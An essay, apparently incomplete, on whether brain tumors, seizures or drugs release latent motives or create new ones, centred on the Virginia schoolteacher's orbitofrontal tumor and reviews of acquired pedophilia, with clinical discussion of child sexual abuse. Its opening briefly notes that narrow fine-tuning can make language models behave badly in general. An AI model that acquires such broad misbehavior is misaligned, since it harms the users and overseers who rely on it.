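# Released or newly created: where motives come from after brain tumors, seizures, stimulation and AI fine-tuning

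## What it means for a motive to be released or newly created

Some adults begin to gamble, pursue forbidden sexual acts or love unfamiliar music after a tumor, seizure disorder, drug or electrode changes their brain. Such a change might release a disposition the person already had, or it might create a new motive. Researchers now ask which of these happens in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, when a little further training on narrow material makes a model behave badly in general.

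Whether a motive was released or newly created matters most when someone has been harmed. One Virginia schoolteacher in a CBS News report remembered no abnormal sexual urges for most of his life. If a man like him starts to pursue children while a tumor grows in his brain, the people judging him need to know whether the tumor gave him the urge or only removed what held it back. The people deciding whether children are safe near him after surgery need to know this too.

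Here, a motive is a standing pull toward some object or outcome, distinct from any acts it leads to. Philosophers have a closely related idea of desire. On the most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire tea is to be disposed to get oneself some, and pleasant thoughts about tea are side effects. Dispositions can exist without ever showing, so a person may have a motive they never act on, just as a glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile.

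### Jackson's doctrine of release

John Hughlings Jackson (1834–1911), a British founder of clinical neurology, gave the classic account of release in his 1884 Croonian Lectures on the evolution and dissolution of the nervous system. He took from the philosopher Herbert Spencer the idea that the nervous system evolved in levels, with newer, more complex centers above older, simpler ones. The higher centers inhibit the lower ones (Wiest, 2012, *Neural and Mental Hierarchies*). When a higher center is damaged, the patient loses whatever it did, such as moving a limb, and the lower centers become active in ways not seen in healthy adults. Jackson called the losses negative symptoms and the new activity positive symptoms. In his view, the disease itself causes only the losses, while healthy tissue produces the positive symptoms.

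Another Victorian physician, John Russell Reynolds, had used the same pair of terms more loosely. For Reynolds, a positive symptom was any "excess or alteration" of the body's vital properties. Jackson's stricter doctrine, when applied to motives, rules out both excess and alteration.

The best evidence for the doctrine comes from reflexes. A newborn grips whatever touches its palm and searches with its mouth for the breast. These reflexes disappear as the frontal cortex matures and return in some adults with extensive frontal injury or Alzheimer's disease, which is why neurologists call them frontal release signs. We know the grasp reflex existed before the injury because we can see it in infants. Release may well also explain why a man starts gambling at sixty, but infancy gives us no such evidence of an urge to gamble, so we need separate evidence that he already had it.

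Others applied Jackson's idea well beyond reflexes. Freud adopted it in his book on aphasia, and the neuroscientist Paul MacLean later described the human brain as combining three brains: reptilian, early mammalian and recent mammalian. Wiest reports that critics have found MacLean's account too simple and inconsistent with current evolutionary theory. The idea of release can still hold, since it requires only that one process restrain another, regardless of when each evolved.

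### Four readings and a small model

There are at least four ways to interpret a change in a person's motives. In release, or disinhibition, restraint weakens and the person acts on a motive they already had. In amplification, a drive grows stronger overall but its objects stay the same, as when someone wants far more sex but with the partners they wanted before. In loss of selectivity, a drive spreads to objects it previously excluded, as if hunger extended to things that are not food. With a new target, an object that had no pull before acquires one of its own.

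Some arithmetic makes the differences exact. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers in arbitrary units. Suppose that a person acts on an object x when

g · v(x) − r > 0

where v(x) is the pull of x, g is the strength of the drive and r is the restraint. Neither g nor r can fall below zero. Start with a person who feels a weak pull and contains it easily.

| What changes | Calculation | Result |
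|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × 2 − 5 | −3, no act |
| Restraint falls from 5 to 1 | 1 × 2 − 1 | +1, act |
| Drive rises from 1 to 3 | 3 × 2 − 5 | +1, act |
| Pull rises from 2 to 6 | 1 × 6 − 5 | +1, act |

Three different changes in the brain end in the same act with the same margin. Somebody who sees only the behavior learns that the total has crossed zero, and cannot tell from that which quantity moved. (In the last row the pull grows from a small beginning. A new target in the strict sense would start from 0.)

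Both halves of the formula have counterparts in published work. The gain corresponds to a factor κ in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), which multiplies the learned value of a cue and reflects the animal's bodily state. κ is above 1 for hunger or a stimulant drug and below 1 for satiety. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* restates the model with κ ranging from zero upward, so multiplying by κ can shrink or enlarge a pull but can never reverse its direction.

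Zhang and colleagues tested the multiplying version on rats that had learned a sequence in which one cue led to another and then to sugar. Some rats received repeated large doses of amphetamine followed by a month's rest. The team then recorded activity in the ventral pallidum, a relay for motivational signals deep in the forebrain. Earlier drug exposure and a fresh dose each raised the response to the cue just before the sugar, when the rats' approach behavior was also strongest. Neither raised the response to the earlier cue, which carried the most predictive information, or to the sugar itself. So experimenters can produce amplification on purpose, without teaching the animal anything new about the reward.

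The restraint term resembles sexual inhibition in the dual control model, which treats sexual excitation and inhibition as independent forces. *Interplay between sexual excitation and inhibition* reports that people's own ratings of the two correlate weakly or not at all. Erick Janssen and John Bancroft, the psychologists who developed the model, insisted on measuring them separately. *Deconstructing Kinsey's Scale* endorses their advice because a single difference score hides what each force contributes. An act reveals even less than a difference score, since it shows only whether the pull was stronger than the restraint.

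If the pull of x is 0, then g · v(x) is 0 however strong the drive becomes. The total is then −r, which cannot exceed 0 even if restraint vanishes, so neither release nor amplification can produce the act. If we could show that an object had no pull before an illness, we could rule out both explanations.

That argument depends on multiplication, but Zhang and colleagues also have an additive version, in which the bodily state adds log κ to the learned value. They needed it to explain an experiment with salt. Rats learned that one tone was followed by a solution three times as salty as seawater, which they disliked, a second by sugar, and a third by nothing. Drugs then depleted the rats of sodium overnight, a condition new to them. Before they tasted salt again, the salt tone set off firing in the ventral pallidum at least as strong as the sugar tone did. In the additive formula, a learned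 value of −1.3 with κ at 5 comes to about +0.3, taking natural logarithms, so repulsion becomes attraction without new learning. However, the rats already knew that the tone meant salt, and the appetite for salt in a sodium-starved animal is innate. The tone followed by nothing showed no such change. A patient's former disgust at something is therefore poor evidence that a later attraction was newly created. Former indifference would be better evidence, if it could be established.

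Loss of selectivity is another way a person can come to act on an object that had no pull. Suppose x has no pull and a similar object y has a pull of 8. With g at 1 and r at 5, the person acts on y, since 8 − 5 is 3, and ignores x. Damage then blurs the boundary between them, and x takes on three quarters of y's pull. The pull of x rises from 0 to 6, and 6 − 5 gives +1, so the person now acts on x too. Drive and restraint have not changed, and x has no history of attraction, but its pull depends on y's. If y lost half its attraction, the pull of x would drop to 3 and the acts would stop. The person would still act on a new target that had its own pull of 6.

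Real cases may mix these changes. *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* describes two professional men with late-life pedophilia, recent increases in sexual behavior and low activity in the right temporal lobe. It suggests that brain disease can cause hypersexuality, a marked rise in sexual drive or behavior, which may then "unmask" a predisposition. In the model, the predisposition is a small v, and a larger g lets it overcome the restraint. Illness might weaken restraint at the same time. From the starting values, either doubling the drive or cutting restraint from 5 to 3 leaves the total at −1. Together they raise it to +1, so it would be a mistake to ask which one "really" caused the act.

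### Latent motives and susceptibilities

"Predisposition" can mean two things. It can mean a latent motive, which the person already had but did not act on and perhaps did not notice. It can also mean a susceptibility, a trait that makes someone more likely to acquire a motive when something disturbs the brain, without the motive being present beforehand. Fair skin predisposes people to sunburn in this second sense, since it makes a burn more likely but there is no burn before the sun causes one.

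A latent motive and a susceptibility to acquiring one are both dispositions, which philosophers usually identify by their stimulus and their manifestation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For a latent motive, the stimulus is an opportunity together with a lapse of restraint, and the manifestation is pursuit. Restraint is what philosophers call a mask, because it blocks the manifestation but leaves the disposition in place, as an antidote stops arsenic from poisoning someone without making the arsenic less poisonous. For a susceptibility, the stimulus is the tumor, the drug or the current, and the manifestation is coming to have a motive. One can therefore tell the two apart by asking what the person would have done on an ordinary day before the illness, with a guarantee of secrecy and a few drinks. Someone with a latent motive might well have acted, while someone with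 only a susceptibility would have had no reason to.

Drug addiction is a useful comparison. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) put the share of people who become addicted after trying heroin at 25 to 40 percent. Genes, sex, hormones, past stress and the setting of drug use all affect how strongly repeated doses sensitize the dopamine system. The people who became addicted differed from the others in how they responded to the drug, and it would be odd to conclude that they had a hidden desire for heroin before they first tried it.

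The salt-starved rats are an intermediate case. They had no appetite for salt before the depletion, so they had no latent motive, but their biology already determined what they would want if they were depleted. Other susceptibilities can leave the object of the motive almost entirely open.

### Brain regions, and wanting without liking

A few brain structures recur in the clinical cases. The orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, helps people value options and restrain impulses; a University of Virginia news page links it to judgment, impulse control and social behavior. The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei inside each temporal lobe, helps attach emotional and motivational significance to what a person perceives. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, hormones and sexual behavior. The nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain, helps motivate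 people to pursue expected rewards. Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger, into the accumbens, the amygdala, the ventral pallidum and other areas.

The model's restraint, drive and pull terms do not map neatly onto the orbitofrontal cortex, the hypothalamus and dopamine system, and the amygdala, respectively. The orbitofrontal cortex serves both valuation and restraint, so damage there could change v as easily as r. Jackson warned that locating the damage that destroys speech is different from locating speech, and the same is true of self-control.

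Dopamine also matters because losing it can reduce wanting, the motivational pull of an object or cue, without reducing liking, the pleasure that the object or cue gives. Berridge (2018) recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues thought the two were the same until the late 1980s, when experiments on rats changed their minds. Robinson and Berridge report that rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and a neighboring region never ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own, but licked their lips as normal rats do when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. People with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, give sweet drinks normal pleasure ratings even when they are apathetic about getting them.

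Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, treats the split between wanting and pleasure as only apparent, and argues that the same specification of a reward explains both the drive to get it and the feeling on receiving it. This is a reasonable view of how evolution sets goals, but experiments still show that an animal can stop pursuing a reward and keep the signs of pleasure. In the model, g · v represents the strength of wanting, so a patient who says that he no longer enjoys gambling may still have a strong motive to gamble.

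People can also want something without noticing, and so misreport their motives, even in a quiet laboratory with nothing at stake. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

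### Evidence that can separate the readings

The evidence that impresses people most is reversal, where the behavior ends after a surgeon removes the tumor or a doctor stops the drug. If the behavior returns when the tumor regrows or the drug resumes, there is very strong evidence that the brain change caused it. But reversal doesn't show whether the change was in restraint, drive or pull, because putting restraint back from 1 to 5, drive from 3 to 1 or pull from 6 to 2 brings the total to −3 each time. Treatment does make it possible to ask the patient whether the pull has gone or is still there but under control, and the answer is useful even though the patient may be wrong. Failure to reverse is ambiguous too. Drug-induced sensitization can last for months or years after the last dose, so a motive that remains after the drug is stopped need not have existed before the drug was taken.

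A person's documented history is more direct evidence of whether a motive was released or newly created. Release and amplification both require the motive to have been present to some degree beforehand, and old diaries, computer records, former partners or earlier complaints may reveal it. Finding such evidence is much more informative than finding none, because a latent motive, by definition, has not been acted on, and a defendant has good reason to deny having had one.

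The breadth of the change is another clue to its cause. If restraint fails generally, other impulses that were barely under control should surface too, such as rude remarks, overeating, reckless spending or theft. A stronger drive should also increase pursuit of its familiar objects. When g goes from 1 to 3, the margin for an object with a pull of 8 rises from 3 to 19, so x can hardly be the only thing the person now pursues more. Loss of selectivity should bring in several neighbors of y, while a new target may appear alone. Breadth is easy to misjudge, though, because a case report may record only the symptom that brought the patient to the clinic. Amplification can also be fairly narrow. Zhang and colleagues give each appetite its own κ, but they allow for spillover between appetites, as when some people addicted to cocaine become hypersexual.

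Insight and inner conflict provide information that the act alone does not. A margin of +1 can come from a pull of 2 against a restraint of 1, or from a drive-weighted pull of 6 against a restraint of 5. In the second case, one would expect the person to struggle, trying to stop, hiding the behavior and perhaps asking for help. A person with little restraint left would have little inner conflict. But knowing an act is wrong and being able to stop are separate abilities, and brain damage can spare one while impairing the other, so a patient's clear explanation of why the behavior is wrong does not show that restraint is intact.

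Whether the object is new to the person matters because nobody can have a settled attraction to something they have never encountered. How much this shows depends on how narrowly the object is described. A patient who suddenly becomes devoted to one singer may have always loved music. The case can look like a new target if the object is the singer, and like amplification or lost selectivity if the object is music. If the lifelong love of music would not have helped predict devotion to this singer in particular, the broad description leaves the main change unexplained.

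Finally, it helps to know what share of exposed people change. If a drug gave most of its users the same compulsion, a latent-motive explanation would require that most people already had the motive. A small share points to something particular about the people affected, the dose or the exact site of damage, but by itself it isn't enough to distinguish a latent motive from a susceptibility. CBS News reported that Patrick Kelly, who chaired neurosurgery at New York University Medical Center, had seen tumors make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic but had never seen one turn anyone into a pedophile. Such rarity fits equally well with a hidden interest that few people have, a vulnerability that few people have, or a tumor that has to grow in a particular place to have this effect.

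## The schoolteacher with an orbitofrontal tumor

In March 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published a case report in the *Archives of Neurology* on the Virginia schoolteacher, whose sexual offending came and went with a tumor in his right orbitofrontal cortex. Lawyers and philosophers have mostly used the case to ask whether he was to blame. Whether the tumor gave him his motive or released one he already had is a separate question, and the case provides less clear evidence on it.

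### The tumor and its return

He had reached forty as a teacher, husband and father with no known offense. Pernu and Elzein (2020), in *From Neuroscience to Law*, report that he had no previous record of sexual interest in children. Pinto (2003), in *Putting the Brain On Trial*, a newspaper article that quotes both neurologists, adds that he said he had never before visited child pornography sites or paid for sex. Neither statement rules out a long-standing interest in adult pornography. If he had one, part of what happened in 2000 was an existing interest growing stronger, and only its extension to children would need a separate explanation.

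During 2000 he began to collect pornography and hide it from his family. Much of it showed children and adolescents, according to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, so his behavior involved victims even before he approached anyone himself. Drawing on the case report, Shapiro (2015) writes in *The Curious Case of "Mr. Oft"* that the man then paid for sex at massage parlors, downloaded child pornography at home and at work, and began to make sexual advances to his prepubescent stepdaughter. After several weeks the girl told his wife, who reported him.

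A court convicted the schoolteacher of child molestation. Pinto writes that the man received drugs meant to chemically castrate him, and that a judge told him to pass a 12-step program for sexual addiction or go to jail. He badly wanted to avoid prison, but he kept asking staff and other clients for sex, and the program expelled him.

The night before his sentencing he went to the University of Virginia's emergency department with a headache. He was thinking of suicide and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady. He propositioned nurses and did not seem to mind that he had urinated on himself. Burns told Pinto there was some concern he was malingering to avoid court. But he walked unsteadily and could not write or copy drawings normally. A brain scan showed an egg-sized tumor that had displaced the right orbitofrontal cortex and distorted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a nearby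 region that supports planning.

Surgeons removed the tumor within days, and the urges disappeared. He completed a Sexaholics Anonymous program and no longer seemed a threat to his wife and stepdaughter, and he later moved back in with them. His headaches then returned and he secretly began collecting pornography again, seven months after the operation by Pinto's account and about a year after it by the others. The tumor had regrown. Surgeons operated again in 2002, and the behavior stopped.

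### Restraint, drive or attraction

The second remission makes it hard to doubt that the tumor caused the change. His arrest, the threat of prison or the treatment program could have explained the first remission, but he had already finished the program when he resumed collecting, and he stopped after another operation. Expectation might have played some part, because he knew by then that a headache could mean a tumor. Still, he hid the collecting, which he would have had little reason to do if he were looking for an excuse.

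The accounts differ on what he collected when the tumor grew back. Shapiro writes that he resumed collecting child pornography, while CBS News, Pinto, and Pernu and Elzein mention only pornography. If the second collection showed adults, the regrowth brought back a strong or poorly restrained sexual drive, but nobody observed an attraction to children returning.

He pursued a wide range of people sexually. He solicited prostitutes, nurses, doctors in training, and the staff and clients of the rehabilitation center. These were adults, so his interest had widened to include children rather than shifted to them from adults. One would expect this widening if his restraint had failed, his drive had risen or his drive had become less selective. A new attraction to children would not by itself explain why he also solicited these adults.

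The medication's failure suggests that he had lost restraint. Chemical castration should weaken sexual drive (g in the model). If the drugs worked as intended, he kept propositioning people despite a weaker drive and the threat of prison, so he must have had little restraint left. This is only a hint, because it depends on the dose and how long he had been taking the drugs.

His own account is harder to use as evidence. He admitted knowing that his actions were wrong, and his efforts to hide them support this. He also said that "the pleasure principle overrode" his restraint, which suggests that some restraint remained but was too weak. That fits the early months, when he hid his collection and his advances were subtle, better than his time in the hospital, when he broke off conversations with his doctor to ask women to go to bed with him. Perhaps his drive grew or widened first and his restraint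 collapsed later, as the tumor grew. Or perhaps his restraint was failing from the start, and private acts came first because they were less risky. Swerdlow's reports of the man's insight also conflict. He told CBS News that the man thought there was nothing wrong with him, but told Pinto that the man had thought he was destined to be an "evil" person.

His sexual history is the weakest part of the evidence. The claim that he had no earlier interest in children seems to rest mainly on his own word, given when he was in trouble with the law. Swerdlow emphasized that the man had a normal history before the tumor. Burns was more cautious and said the tumor might have released existing urges, "but that's a tough debate, we just don't know." George Thomas, a philosopher whom Pinto interviewed, was sure that the man "had to have the impulse somewhere within him" and that the tumor only made it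 hard to resist. Thomas's argument, like Jackson's doctrine, assumes that damage cannot add or redirect a motive. As a schoolteacher, the man had presumably spent years around children without a known complaint. That is evidence against a strong earlier attraction, but hardly any evidence against a weak one that he could easily control.

### Joyal's 64 cases

In 1972, Lesniak and colleagues had already linked frontal lobe damage with pedophilia in a 60-year-old man with a tumor at the base of the right frontal lobe, though Swerdlow believed the schoolteacher's case was the first known. Both men are among the 64 people in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023), a systematic review of what neurologists call acquired pedophilia. The term covers sexual behavior toward children that first appears with a neurological disorder, whether or not the person's sexual preference has changed.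 All but one of the 64 were men. The behavior began at an average age of almost 53, whereas ordinary pedophilia usually emerges in adolescence or early adulthood.

The case reports documented earlier sexual interests for only 26 of the 64. Five of those 26, or 19 percent, had a pedophilic interest before the brain disease, and 21 reportedly did not. If none of the other 38 had an earlier interest, the share among all 64 would be 8 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 67 percent. Most of the missing histories come from a 1947 report that contributed 24 men with encephalitis lethargica, an epidemic brain inflammation, or the parkinsonism that followed it. Joyal's abstract gives the 19 percent without mentioning that it is based on 26 cases, so readers could easily take it for a share of the whole group.

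Whether 19 percent is high depends on how common sexual interest in children is among men generally. In *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia*, Tenbergen, Wittfoth and colleagues (2015) estimate that about 1 percent of men have a true pedophilic preference and that up to 5 percent have some such fantasies. At those rates, we would expect at most one or two of the 26 people to have had an earlier interest. Five would then suggest that people who already have the interest are more likely to offend after brain disease, as the release account predicts. But Tenbergen and colleagues also describe an older anonymous survey in which 21 percent of 193 male students admitted some degree of sexual interest in children, and compared with that figure, five in 26 is not unusual. I put more weight on the lower estimates, because a case history is likely to record only a fairly obvious interest.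 However, doctors may be more likely to record a sexual history when there is something to report.

Joyal concludes that most of these cases reflect general impulsivity or hypersexuality rather than a true change of sexual preference. The table of cases gives good support for impulsivity or hypersexuality. One man with frontal damage shoplifted and could not manage money or hold a job, and another with a tumor in the hypothalamus went bankrupt. Many patients exposed themselves in public or harassed adults. There are exceptions, such as a man treated for Parkinson's disease who tested as excellent in attention and self-management and seemed impulsive only about sex. Questionnaires may also miss impulsivity. *Out-of-Control Sexual Behavior in an Orbitofrontal Cortex-Damaged Elderly Patient* describes a patient who scored in the normal range on a standard impulsiveness scale.

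The second part is harder to establish. Joyal acknowledges that the reports seldom describe the patients' sexual fantasies, and without those descriptions it is difficult to know whether a preference changed. So the cases give little evidence of new preferences, but they could not have revealed many even if patients had developed them.

General impulsivity also doesn't explain why 21 people approached children if they had no earlier interest in them and their preferences did not change. In the model, losing restraint cannot lead to an act when there is no pull toward it. Joyal proposes that inhibition works at more than one point. It can hold back an act, but it can also make an unsuitable person less sexually relevant before the question of acting arises. Joyal calls this second process devaluation and links it to the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. If damage stops devaluation, sexual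 drive loses its selectivity, and a person may approach children without preferring them or having wanted them before. Offending without a preference is common even in people with no brain disease. Tenbergen and colleagues report that only about half of those who sexually abuse children are pedophilic.

### Predisposition or a shared network

Mendez and Shapira (2011), in *Pedophilic behavior from brain disease*, favor the view that such motives are released rather than newly created. They studied eight patients, most of whom had mainly frontal disorders. Two others, who were being treated for Parkinson's disease, were markedly hypersexual but kept their insight and concern. Mendez and Shapira propose that brain disease can bring out "a predisposition to sexual attraction for children" in different ways, depending on where the damage is. Frontal damage would weaken the patient's restraint,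 damage to the right temporal lobe would make him preoccupied with sex, and damage to deeper structures such as the hypothalamus would make him hypersexual.

Their wording could mean that the patients had a latent motive beforehand or only a susceptibility, and the histories do not settle which. In Joyal's table, two of the eight patients had an earlier pedophilic interest, three did not, and the information is missing from the reports on the other three. Release is a natural explanation for the two with an earlier interest. For the three without one, it requires either that they had a hidden interest or that "predisposition" means only a susceptibility.

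Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues (2021), in *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders*, looked for a common location in the brain. Their 19 patients had damage in very different places, so they used lesion network mapping to find the regions each damaged area normally works with. They traced each patient's lesion onto a standard brain, then used scans of 100 healthy people at rest to find the regions whose activity rose and fell with activity at the lesion site. When they overlaid the 19 maps, 95 percent of the lesions were connected to a single network that included the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides, part of the right temporal lobe, and regions toward the back of the brain's midline. Other researchers' experiments link parts of this network to restraining actions and understanding other people's minds.

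All 19 patients had general problems with impulse control, and seven were hypersexual. Scarpazza and colleagues argue that acquired pedophilia requires impulse control and social understanding to fail together, which makes the release of latent urges "less likely," though they add that the claim needs further exploration. Their own patients fit the argument poorly, because moral judgment and social understanding were impaired in nine but intact in four, including the schoolteacher, with no data on the other six. Even if impulse control and social understanding had both failed in every patient, a person who loses two kinds of restraint still needs a motive to act. The argument counts against release only if poor social understanding changes whom a person finds attractive, which the study did not test.

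The mapping also has limits. Scarpazza and colleagues had the original scans for only two patients, and traced seven lesions from written descriptions. They did not compare the 19 lesions with lesions in patients who never offended, so the network might be one that many disinhibited patients share. They also pooled brain-imaging studies of 436 men with ordinary pedophilia and found no consistent abnormality. That is some reason to think the lesion patients' condition differs from ordinary pedophilia. But the mapping used visible lesions, while the pooled studies looked for subtle differences in group averages, so the results could differ even if the conditions overlapped.

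One of the 19 patients shows how two changes might combine. *An unusual case of acquired pedophilic behavior following compression of orbitofrontal cortex* (Sartori, Scarpazza and colleagues, 2016) describes a man with a clivus chordoma, a tumor that grows from embryonic remnants in the bone at the base of the skull. The tumor pressed on both the orbitofrontal cortex and the hypothalamus. The title of their later summary, *Pedophilia emerging in a 64 years old pediatrician*, gives his age and profession. He behaved in a sexually inappropriate way toward a girl in a kindergarten. He had also stolen from a museum shop, developed obsessions and compulsions, and done poorly on a test of suppressing automatic answers.

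Pressure on the orbitofrontal cortex could have weakened the pediatrician's restraint while pressure on the hypothalamus strengthened his sexual drive, and small changes in both can together lead to an act. As in the schoolteacher's case, the behavior receded with treatment, but the pediatrician had trouble understanding morality and was unaware of his deficits, while the schoolteacher knew he was doing wrong. Joyal lists no earlier interest in children, which means somewhat more for a pediatrician, who works with children every day, than for most men. But the same two changes could also have led him to act on a weak attraction he had always contained, so the double compression does not show whether the cause was release or loss of selectivity.

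### What the experts agreed on

In *Acquired Pedophilia* (2023), Scarpazza, Costa and colleagues, including Swerdlow, tried to settle how clinicians should recognize the condition. They used the Delphi method, in which experts vote on statements over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Thirteen people who had published cases voted first, followed by a group of journal editors, and a statement passed if at least 75 percent of each group agreed. Only 40 of the 560 editors invited took part, so the result reflects the views of people already interested in the condition, some of whom had a stake in it because they had published case reports.

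Twelve of the 13 experts agreed that acquired pedophilia arises in people "who have never manifested pedophilic interests or urges before." Yet the same paper reports that some patients admit they had a sexual interest in children before their illness but never acted on it. The two statements are compatible only if "manifested" means openly shown. In that case, the definition covers released motives as well as new ones, and we cannot tell from a diagnosis of acquired pedophilia which kind the patient had.

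The panel also listed signs that should make clinicians suspect a neurological cause, including unplanned acts and no attempt to hide the abuse. But the schoolteacher hid his collection from his family for months and made subtle advances to a child in his own home. A clinician who relied on those signs might have missed his tumor. The signs may describe patients with advanced frontal damage better than patients who can still partly restrain themselves.

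*Mental Insanity Assessment of Pedophilia* (2018), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, Scarpazza, Pennati and Sartori, argues that a patient's earlier preferences are legally irrelevant because what matters is how his behavior changed with the disease. The panel agreed. This may be right for deciding guilt, but it is a poor guide to whether children will be safe. A man who wanted sexual contact with children before his tumor may still want it after surgery, with only his recovered restraint to stop him. If the tumor caused the attraction, removing the tumor might end the attraction until the tumor regrows. The schoolteacher's stepdaughter was living with him again when the risk of regrowth became a practical question. Eighty-five percent of the experts but only 70 percent of the editors supported a statement that it would be useful for papers on the subject to include victims'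 perspectives, so the statement failed.

### Hidden histories and missing cases

Patients are about as likely to conceal an earlier sexual interest in children as anything else in their medical history. Tenbergen and colleagues note that men who seek help on their own often disclose such an interest, while men already involved with the courts are less likely to. In the student survey, 9 percent said they would have sex with a child if they were certain of never being caught. That question comes close to testing for a latent motive. One of the patients in *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* denied any sexual interest in children when doctors examined him, but Joyal counts him among the five who had one before the disease. We don't know how many of the 21 patients recorded as having no earlier interest were classified that way on their word alone.

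Forensic investigation can date the start of a behavior better than a clinical interview can. One of the two men in Scarpazza and colleagues' 2018 paper had a large tumor over the right frontal and parietal lobes and had molested a boy near a primary school. Records showed that he had made sexual comments to women during military service decades earlier. Parents said they had repeatedly seen him masturbating near the school fence over the previous year and a half, but never before that. Their accounts date the public behavior well, but nobody proposed a reliable way to date the attraction. The Delphi panel considered a reaction-time test that might help show whether the urges began late, but neither the experts nor the editors gave it enough support.

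The published cases probably underrepresent men who had an earlier sexual interest in children. Doctors are likely to see a man with a brain tumor and a known history of abusing children as an ordinary repeat offender, and a definition that requires a new interest gives them a reason to leave him out. Striking cases are also more likely to be published, and a case is more striking if the man stops offending after surgeons remove his tumor than if he continues. These biases don't undermine the schoolteacher's second remission, but they make the published cases a poor sample for estimating how often brain disease releases a motive.

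The label adds to the confusion because, as Joyal points out, repeated sexual behavior with children can meet the standard psychiatric criteria for pedophilic disorder without any evidence of fantasies or preference. Some of the 64 cases involved adolescents of 15 or 16, who are outside the usual definition of pedophilia. Researchers can measure arousal more directly by recording changes in the penis while a man looks at images of people of different ages. According to Tenbergen and colleagues, this method wrongly identifies only 4 or 5 percent of men without the preference as having it, but misses around four in ten men who do. A positive result before surgery and a negative one after would be useful evidence that the attraction itself had changed, though a single negative result would be weak evidence that a man had no such attraction.

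Disinhibition alone does not easily explain the near absence of women. Only one of the 64 was a woman, a 39-year-old with multiple sclerosis, though women also get brain tumors, strokes and dementia. Women offend less often than men, but female offenders are not that rare. In victim surveys, 14 to 24 percent of sexually abused males and 6 to 14 percent of sexually abused females reported a female perpetrator. Doctors may fail to recognize or publish cases in women. If the difference is real, the sexes must already differ before the illness, either in a latent motive (how many have the interest) or in something else, such as how strong their sexual drive is or how their brains respond to damage.

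Most people with orbitofrontal damage, including many who become disinhibited, never abuse a child. The exact site of the damage can't fully explain why a few do, because the behavior has also followed lesions in the temporal lobes, the hypothalamus, the basal ganglia and other parts of the frontal lobes. Release could easily explain why such cases are rare. If 1,000 men lost their sexual restraint and 1 to 5 percent already had a sexual interest in children, only 10 to 50 would have a motive to release. The numbers would be just as small if the damage created a new interest only in a few susceptible people. The Delphi panel called for a survey of everyone charged with sexual offenses against children in a given region, which would show how many have a brain disease. Researchers would also have to follow people with orbitofrontal damage who have not offended, and ask them in confidence how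 their attractions have changed, to learn what the disease contributes.

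## Frontal damage, borrowed actions and new interests

In the early 1980s the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal damage whose actions seemed to be prompted by the objects around them. If he was right, damage that weakens restraint can release an act even when the person had no earlier, private wish for its object.

### Objects as orders

In *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983), Lhermitte showed a patient an everyday object such as a glass, brought it within reach of one hand and watched. Most people would ask what he wanted them to do with it, but his patients took the object and used it, as if he had ordered them to. He called this utilization behavior and reported five cases. He suspected damage to the orbital surface of the frontal lobe and perhaps to the head of the caudate nucleus, a deep structure closely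 connected with the frontal lobes. He explained the behavior with a version of Jackson's release doctrine, in which the frontal lobes normally hold back the parietal lobes, which help guide the hands toward things a person sees and touches.

*Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reports that a patient notices no gap between his actions and his intentions, and will claim that "he wanted to do that." But the examiner had chosen the object, so the patient may have started to want to use it only when it appeared, or may have inferred the wish from what his hands were doing.

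In 1986 Lhermitte and two colleagues reported that 96 percent of 29 patients with focal frontal damage either used objects in this way or imitated the examiner's gestures. Scans of 26 of them showed damage in the lower half of the front part of one or both frontal lobes. *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II* (1986) describes two patients whom Lhermitte observed in a doctor's office, a lecture room, a car, a garden, an apartment and a gift shop. They behaved as though each place contained an order to do whatever people do there. When he told them his home was a museum, they stared at the furniture and commented on each picture. He named this wider condition environmental dependency syndrome and noted that a patient's psychological traits influenced its form.

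When a doctor holds out a glass, a patient might reasonably take it as a request. In *The origins of utilization behaviour* (1989), Tim Shallice and colleagues therefore gave a man with damage to the lower inner part of both frontal lobes other tasks to do, without drawing his attention to the objects nearby. He still picked them up and used them. The researchers called this spontaneous form "incidental" and the form that appears only when an examiner presents the object "induced." He used the objects most often in the brief gaps between tasks, and more during listening and speaking tasks than during tasks that occupied his eyes and hands.

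A model by Shallice and the psychologist Donald Norman explains this pattern. In their account, people store familiar actions, such as cutting with scissors, as a kind of program called a schema. Seeing scissors activates the schema for cutting. Active schemas inhibit one another, and the strongest one controls behavior. When this competition would give the wrong result, a supervisory system that depends on the frontal lobes strengthens one schema or suppresses another. If that system is damaged, seeing scissors may be enough to make a person start cutting, unless another task is already using their hands.

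How often patients do this depends heavily on how researchers test for it. In *Utilization behavior*, Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010) added a third method, in which patients describe an everyday activity while the examiner suddenly uncovers objects. Iaccarino and colleagues report that the group later tried all three methods on 30 patients with frontal damage. The group found no cases with Shallice's method, three with Lhermitte's and 12 with the new one. Rates in frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease of the frontal and temporal lobes, have ranged from zero to about 80 percent. Lhermitte also found imitation or utilization in 18 patients with major depression, so neither sign proves a frontal lesion.

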